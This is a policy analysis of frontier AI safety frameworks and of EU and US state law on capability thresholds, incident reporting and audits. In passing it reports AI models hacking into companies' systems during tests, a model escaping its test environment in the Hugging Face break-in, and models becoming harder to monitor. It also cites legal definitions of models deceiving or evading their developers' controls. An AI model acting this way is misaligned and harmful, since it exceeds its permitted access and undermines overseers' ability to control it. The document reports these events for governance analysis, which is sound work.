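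Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress dramatically accelerates for reasons that probably include automation. The second test requires the company to "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two years' progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

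METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used internal data to examine Anthropic's position. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The public cannot fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted a lot of the review, partly to avoid showing others how to go faster, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

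On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Only a day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. A company can therefore meet this threshold before any of its models does. Such a threshold makes sense as an early warning, but a legislature would struggle to attach duties to it, because there may be no particular model to secure or withhold.

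Later that month Anthropic announced it would delay the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

### How companies changed their own rules

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The most important change came on 24 February, when Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which removed the company's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks at an acceptable level. That commitment, made in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), had applied regardless of what other developers did.

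Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses while the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The company that paused also becomes less able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

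Anthropic did keep a conditional pledge to delay development. The pledge applies if the company has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic would then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may resume sooner if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Competitors will rarely be far enough behind to trigger the pledge if, as Amodei says, only a few months often separate the leading US companies. Anthropic also promises to follow its own recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same, and says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

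Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a pause by one company may achieve little. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The problem Anthropic describes is a good reason for a rule that covers every developer. The company accepts this in its policy, which says that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate.

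OpenAI had already made its framework more flexible in April 2025. The second version allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The new version also no longer tracks persuasion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that society should deal with some milder risks from persuasive AI, but argues that no societal response could cope with a model that reached the old Critical level.

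In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which dated back to 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by early December. Its November account of how it manages risk describes new safety reviews and safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) but doesn't announce a new edition, and the company was still using the old Critical label when it released GPT-6 Cyber that month.

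OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company's practices fit the requirements in California and Europe, and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among senior staff elsewhere.

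OpenAI has faced the same competitive problem as Anthropic. It says that pausing training put it at a disadvantage, and that it had to choose without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has since proposed shared capability thresholds, under which any company about to cross one would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate.

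### How an independent assessment scored the frameworks

The most detailed independent assessment of the frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. It scores the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. The assessors supported each company's score on each criterion with quotations and reasons.

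Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, while the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best existing score on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best existing practices would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. SaferAI's own staff helped write the proposal the criteria are based on, and the assessors compared a young field with industries that have had decades to develop their rules. They also graded documents, so a careful company would score badly if its framework was vague, and a detailed framework might get a careless company a good score. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0 of its policy.

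The findings about wording are harder to dismiss, because anyone can check them against the texts. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks often use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions, so outsiders cannot easily predict what a company will do or show that it has broken a commitment. A legislature that copied these thresholds into law would have to add the missing definitions before a court could enforce the law.

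## What European Union law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes general safety duties on the companies behind the most capable models, and a code of practice describes how a company can meet them. Neither text contains a capability threshold that applies to every developer. Under the code, each company writes its own. The Act lets the European Commission demand a model's withdrawal from the market, among other powers over individual models.

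### From training run to incident report

The stricter part of the Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU. A model belongs to this group if it has high-impact capabilities, as evaluated with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities, but a provider (the Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) could also have to notify the European Commission about a model trained with far less compute. The provider would have trouble knowing when it has to do so, because the Act doesn't name a benchmark or a score.

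A provider must give notice within two weeks of the model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. A provider that uses the same notice to rebut the presumption has to prove its case, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* page, and the Commission must reject insufficiently supported arguments. If a provider doesn't give notice, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk once it learns that the model meets the test. The Commission must publish a current list of the models with systemic risk, although it may protect trade secrets.

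Providers of these models then have four additional duties, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reprints from the consolidated law:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, "without undue delay"
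- to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack

The duties are the same for every model in the group, whether it barely passes 10²⁵ FLOP or can break into corporate networks by itself. CSIS points out that the Act does not mandate third-party evaluations, so the provider can evaluate its own model. None of the duties requires the provider to get official approval before releasing a model.

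### The tiers that providers write

The code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. It concentrates on four dangers, which Maldonado lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

A company that signs the code writes a framework, much like those developers already had. It identifies the risks from its model, works out scenarios in which they could cause harm, and estimates how serious they are. It then compares the estimates with "systemic risk tiers" it has defined itself.

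CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these tiers must be measurable, based on what the model can do, and fixed in advance. The provider also writes acceptance criteria for judging whether the risk at each tier is tolerable. Under the code, the provider commits to using these judgments to decide whether to continue developing, releasing or using the model. If any systemic risk is unacceptable, the provider is not supposed to release the model.

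For example, a provider might define three tiers for cyber risk: the model cannot take over a test network, it can do so with an expert's help, or it can do so alone. The provider might accept the second tier with ordinary safeguards, but accept the third only if it limits sales of access to vetted security firms. These tiers are invented, but they have the form that the code specifies.

The form is more precise than that of many company frameworks that SaferAI assessed. CSET emphasises that fixing the criteria in advance stops a provider from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. This protection is limited because the framework is also supposed to change. The law firm BCLP describes it as a dynamic document that the provider must assess at least once a year. A provider could presumably raise a tier between models if it could justify the change.

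Signatories to the code recognise that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods in the testing behind the tiers, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Before putting a model on the market, they must send the AI Office a report on how they identified and analysed its risks.

### What the AI Office can do about a lax tier

Suppose a provider puts a model in its highest cyber tier if the model succeeds in at least eight of ten attempts on a test network. Its model succeeds six times, so the provider releases it with ordinary safeguards. The AI Office thinks this is reckless.

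The office could start with an informal dialogue or formally request documents straight away. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91* page shows that the Commission can ask for anything it needs to assess compliance, which would include the provider's reasons for choosing eight.

The Commission could then test the model itself or appoint independent experts. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow it to demand the model's weights, its source code and any level of access the provider's own staff have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what the testers were doing. These testing rights are stronger than those a company would normally give an outside evaluator.

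If the evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission could request specific safeguards. Where "necessary and appropriate", it could also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* page. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

The AI Office therefore has a good deal of power over a provider with lax tiers, but it would have to base its case on the danger of the provider's model or on the provider's failure to mitigate risk. Winning the case would not impose a number lower than eight on the rest of the industry. Other providers could still use eight in their frameworks, though they would know what had happened to their competitor.

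A capability threshold might become legally binding in one way. During a dialogue with the AI Office, a provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding by decision. If a provider offered to lock down any version of its model that succeeded three times in ten, the Commission could perhaps make that threshold binding. It would apply only to that provider, which would also have proposed the number.

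### Signatories and everyone else

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A company that does not adhere to the code still has all the duties in the Act and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Act itself never mentions systemic risk tiers, so such a company could argue that it manages risk well without them. The tiers, which are the part of European law that most resembles a capability threshold, are therefore optional.

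Providers that sign the code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission must take their commitments under it into account when setting a fine. Harmonised European standards would eventually carry more weight, because a provider that follows one is legally presumed to have met the duties it covers. A standard could include common capability levels, which would push companies towards the same thresholds, though following it would still be optional.

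### The provisions closest to a capability threshold

Four of the Act's powers somewhat resemble a binding capability threshold. The table shows whether they and the code's tiers meet the four conditions. "Known use" covers the period up to late November 2026.

| Provision | Public authority sets the line | Stated level of capability | Duty to secure, restrict or withhold | Enforceable | Known use |
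|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation under Annex XIII | Yes | No | General duties only | Yes | None confirmed |
| Alert from the scientific panel | No, the panel advises | No | No | No | None confirmed |
| Benchmarks added by delegated act | Yes | Possible | General duties only | Yes | None confirmed |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | None confirmed |
| Tiers in the code of practice | No | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Signatories write them |

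When the Commission designates a model below the compute threshold, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. Several concern capability, including the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its ability to learn new tasks. The annex also mentions models that work with biological sequences, so a specialised skill can count towards designation.

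The only fixed number in the annex, however, is 10,000 registered business users. If at least that many in the EU have access to a model, the law presumes that it has a high impact on the internal market. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines this approach. A model's popularity may be a sensible reason to worry about manipulation or widespread failures, but it has little to do with whether the model can help somebody make a weapon.

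The Commission designates models based on an overall assessment, so a provider can't tell from a score that its model will be designated. The provider of a designated model has the same four duties as the provider of any other model in the group. It can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only if there are new reasons. The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation.

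A scientific panel of independent experts supports the AI Office. The law firm Freshfields explains that the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a systemic risk. The Commission may then designate the model, but the alert alone imposes nothing on the provider. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf.

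Alerts could still be useful for a capability threshold because the experts might notice a dangerous model before the Commission does, particularly if it was trained with little compute.

The Commission's power to revise the compute threshold also allows it to "supplement benchmarks and indicators" by delegated act. It can revise the criteria in Annex XIII the same way.

The most promising route to a capability threshold in existing law is for the Commission to name a cyber test and a score at which models would count as having high-impact capabilities. But under the Act's explanatory text, benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality" as well as of capability and risk. A test of one dangerous skill fits that description poorly, since a model could be excellent at finding software flaws and mediocre at everything else. Reaching the score would also only bring the model under the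 general duties, without obliging the provider to lock it down.

According to LexisNexis, the internal note that lowered the priority of the systemic-risk criteria gave top priority to the procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission adopted those procedures in July. Prioritizing them is understandable with enforcement due to begin in August, but it left the capability test without any numbers.

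The Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model has the consequences that a binding threshold would need, but the law doesn't state what triggers it. A developer therefore cannot tell what its model would have to do before the Commission found a restriction "necessary and appropriate".

The July procedures add an emergency version. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding (one based on first appearance) that the provider has broken the Act. Because this power depends on a breach, the Commission could not use it against a provider that had met all its duties, however capable the model.

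The Commission could perhaps combine these powers by publishing guidance that it would normally seek to restrict any model scoring above a specified level on a specified test. Developers could then plan around that score. Legally, though, the guidance would only describe how the Commission intended to use its discretion, and the Commission would have to justify each restriction separately.

### Enforcement since August 2026

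The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

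The Commission can fine a provider if it shows that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act, gave misleading information, refused a requested measure, or denied access to a model the Commission wanted to evaluate. The provider gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The first test of these powers arose before they took effect, with the Hugging Face break-in in July and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials were already considering whether to follow up more formally.

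On 29 August the AI Office issued its first formal requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides into two groups. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. The other requests concerned safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, but the Commission did not name their recipients.

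In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed closely match those of the August requests, so she may have been describing the same letters. However, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office sent the letters on the advice of the scientific panel, which Virkkunen had convened on 9 October, so they may be new.

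Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

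The Act's wording partly supports the Commission, because providers must mitigate risks from a model's development as well as its release. But a lawyer could argue that this duty begins only when the model reaches the market. The dispute matters for any future capability threshold, because a model can be dangerous before its release, and a threshold tied to release would not cover that danger.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November. According to a report by the news site Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), officials asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. They also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

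That month, three advocacy groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked the Commission to go beyond requesting information and use the rest of its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal of models from the market. This suggests that enforcement had not visibly gone beyond information requests, and the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these rules.

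The letter also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers claim. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, such as how much compute they used and how their models performed in evaluations. They are right, because a provider calculates the compute total that brings its model under the stricter rules, runs the tests, and writes the tiers it compares the results with. Since the July procedures already let the Commission demand a model's weights and source code, the EU probably lacks skilled testers and equipment rather than legal authority.

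## What California, New York and Illinois require

California, New York and Illinois go further than European law in one respect, by requiring large developers to write down capability thresholds and follow them. But none of the three states can block the release of a model for being too capable.

### California's duty to describe thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047. It requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects. One subject is "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to tell whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

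A framework that never mentioned thresholds would presumably break the law. It is less clear whether a developer could omit a threshold for a particular danger, as Anthropic's current scaling policy does for cyberattacks.

The law lets the developer decide how high to set each threshold. It doesn't specify how much help with a weapon is too much, and a developer may have several tiers or only one. The attorney general could perhaps argue that an absurdly high threshold cannot identify dangerous models, but the law contains no figure for a court to compare it with.

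The developer also chooses the tests. SB 53 specifies no benchmark and doesn't require testers to try to elicit a model's full capabilities. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of use, so a developer could apparently write that it seldom uses them.

The developer also decides what happens after a model crosses a threshold. It must explain in its framework how it applies safeguards based on its assessments, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. If a developer promised in its framework only that senior managers would meet to discuss any model above the top threshold, the state could not enforce anything beyond that meeting.

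Common thresholds might still emerge through technical standards. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body agreed on a capability level for cyberattacks, the developer would have to say how it approaches that standard, but could choose a different level and explain why.

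### Reports and penalties

Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can put this information in a system card, which leading companies publish anyway. It can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years.

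California also covers models that a company uses but has not released. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

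- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Crossing a capability threshold is not on the list, so a developer doesn't have to alert the state when a model crosses one. The state might learn of it from the developer's next summary on internal use, or from the transparency report if the developer releases the model.

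The July break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified either. There are no reports of deaths or injuries, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. OpenAI would probably have had to report it under SB 53 only if its model had used the kind of deception the law describes.

A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the maximum European fine is 3%. The attorney general might be able to count several violations in one episode, but would need hundreds to match the European maximum.

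The penalty clause in SB 53 covers only large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has to publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but the law specifies no civil penalty if it doesn't. SB 53 also gives the state no power to delay a release or withdraw a model, though the state keeps its powers under other laws.

ARI complained that the attorney general would have to depend partly on whistleblowers. The law bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general or a federal authority. It protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that the company had ignored its own threshold would have to rely on California's general whistleblower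 law.

### Why catastrophic risk is a measure of harm

All three states use the same definition of catastrophic risk, with its limits of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and can come from developing, storing, using or releasing a frontier model. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model plays one of these parts:

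- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it
- evading the control of its developer or user

These figures measure harm to people and property, so a test of the model alone cannot show whether the risk is present. Suppose a model can help design a dangerous virus. The risk of 50 deaths may be remote if the developer keeps the model on a secure server and lets only ten vetted scientists use it, but it could be considerable if the developer publishes the weights, even though the model's capability is the same.

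The phrase "expert-level assistance" in SB 53 comes closest to describing a capability. The law uses it only to describe one way a disaster could happen, and doesn't specify what kind of expert it means or how to test for that level of help. A legislature could have turned the phrase into a threshold by requiring particular safeguards for any model able to give such assistance.

The definition also leaves out some abilities that developers worry about. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, so it would seem to exclude an attack on a power grid by criminals who closely directed the model, even if they could not have succeeded without it. The single-incident rule excludes harm that accumulates across incidents. If criminals used a model for 2,000 ransomware attacks costing $1 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single attack would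 come near the limit.

A company that designed its thresholds to match the statute could therefore pay little attention to how much its model helps human hackers, which Google DeepMind's cyber threshold measures.

The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A model that only repeats what is in a library therefore doesn't create a catastrophic risk under the law, which makes the exclusion a little like the baselines in developers' frameworks.

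### What New York removed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law no longer contains this ban, although some sources say it does.

Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature would make the following year. The amending bill passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. That bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the whole of the original article with a new one. None of the new article's ten sections prohibits a release because of the risk it would create.

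The official code, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), lists the same ten sections, with an effective date of 1 January 2027. Guides from December 2025, such as Peltz and Lawrence's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* (2025), describe the version that the legislature has since replaced.

New York's dropped ban would have required developers to withhold a model that posed an "unreasonable risk". This was not quite a binding capability threshold, because unreasonable risk is a judgment about likely harm rather than a stated level of capability. A court would have had to decide what was unreasonable, possibly after the release. Still, the ban would have let New York challenge a release even if the developer's own framework permitted it. None of the three current laws lets a state do this.

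Much of the new text of New York's RAISE Act follows California's law, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that several important provisions of the original bill survived. New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles its thresholds, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. New York also gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, and an office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law.

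The new Act prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This is only a registration scheme, because the statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts and includes nothing about what its models can do. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

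The new office can write rules to implement the Act and can consider further reporting requirements. These could make the law more demanding, for example by requiring developers to explain how they tested each threshold. A rule that imposed a threshold would probably exceed the office's powers, because the Act leaves the choice of thresholds to developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
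| Framework required from | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
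| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, but the statute applies that limit only to a first violation.

### What an Illinois auditor checks

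Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law copies California's clause on thresholds but adds annual independent audits, which have no equivalent in California or New York (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

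The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to hire a third party each year from 1 January 2028 to check its compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries. The auditor must have relevant experience, including access to experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result.

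The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

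The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can request access to the report, but the developer may redact the version they see.

An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests in its framework, recorded the results honestly and applied the safeguards it promised. The auditor doesn't have to rerun the tests or judge the thresholds themselves. The law's list of materials doesn't mention access to the model, although an auditor could argue that it reasonably needs that access.

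Such audits could still be valuable. An auditor that has to assess internal controls would find it hard to approve a framework that leaves unclear who makes the final decision. A company might also keep more careful records if it knew an outsider would read them.

### California's laws on auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires frontier developers to use these auditors. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text states that the law doesn't require any developer to hire one or undergo an audit (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

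Applicants must propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency will consider these when it decides whom to designate, so it could reject an applicant with poor tests. But it won't necessarily choose a common test or threshold, so two designated organizations could measure the same danger differently.

An earlier version would have given these bodies much more influence. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models and to withdraw certification from models that failed their requirements. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise. Certification would have been voluntary, but this protection would have given developers a strong reason to meet the organizations' requirements.

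Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard counts only as relevant evidence in such a lawsuit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. That is accurate, but developers do not have to use the framework.

The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check compliance with state AI laws. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may carry out such an audit without registering. A registered auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or personal interest would compromise its independence. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the registry.

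These laws may help create a profession of third-party assessors that later regulation could use. For now, SB 53 creates little mandatory work for them, because it only requires developers to describe how they use third parties.

### A threshold raised just before a release

Suppose a large developer's framework requires it to restrict a model to vetted security firms if the model takes over a test network in at least three of ten attempts. A new model succeeds in five. On Monday the company raises the threshold to eight, and on Wednesday it releases the model to everyone. Three weeks later it publishes the new framework and explains that competitors already offer similar models.

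If the company had not changed its framework, the release would have clearly violated all three laws. Raising the threshold first probably makes the release legal. Each law gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. None requires the developer to wait before relying on the change, or sets a standard for the justification.

In California, a developer's framework must describe how the developer updates it, so the attorney general could first check whether the developer followed that procedure. If the developer had promised in the framework that its board would approve any change, and then made one without board approval, it would have violated the framework.

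The attorney general might also argue that the old threshold still applied on Wednesday because the public had not seen the new one. The company would reply that the 30 days run from the change, which suggests that a change can take effect before publication. The statute doesn't settle this, but the company's reading seems more natural.

The transparency report might cause the company more trouble. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results by Wednesday. If the report said that the model was below the company's threshold, without mentioning that it had raised the threshold two days earlier, the attorney general could call this materially misleading. The company would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It could avoid the problem by disclosing the change.

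If the attorney general won, the company would pay up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 would not let the state take the model off the market or restore the old threshold.

New York's attorney general will be able to make the same arguments from 2027, and could seek up to $3 million for any violation after the first. By then the state's new office might require companies to submit changes to their frameworks, perhaps before a release. The office would then have notice of a change but no power to reject it. Under the bill as first passed, the attorney general could have argued that the release itself created an unreasonable risk.

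From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could find out when the company changed the threshold and who approved the change. But if the company had followed the rules, the auditor would have to report that it had substantially complied. The audit is annual, so the report might also appear many months after the release. An auditor would be more useful if the company had changed the threshold secretly, because the internal records might reveal a change that the state could not otherwise discover.

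California's laws on auditors would make little difference. The company could ask a verification organization to review the new threshold, but it could release the model without a review.

### Early assessments of the laws

CSIS sees signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and points to similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The first detailed studies of the state laws appeared in autumn 2026. AEI concluded in October that mandatory transparency is "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

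*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in November, also supports California's approach but puts more emphasis on what is missing. It argues that California will need to do more than SB 53 to govern advanced AI. The state will need to find better ways to evaluate models and assess companies' claims, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

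The first two recommendations address gaps in the statute, which doesn't require independent tests and defines incidents narrowly. The Carnegie report also identifies choices that California still has to make, including how detailed frameworks should be. More detail could make frameworks easier to enforce. If California expected each one to state a threshold, a test and a response, the attorney general could check the company's conduct against them, even though the company would still choose the numbers.

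The report's contributors know the law well. Singer also worked on the 2025 California report that first outlined this approach, another contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a third now works at Anthropic, which the law regulates. Unsurprisingly, they support the basic design, but they notably also want stronger checks.

There is little experience to judge the laws by. California's has applied for less than a year, and the main duties in the other two states have not yet taken effect. California's Office of Emergency Services will start publishing annual summaries of incident reports in January 2027, and the attorney general will do the same for whistleblower reports.

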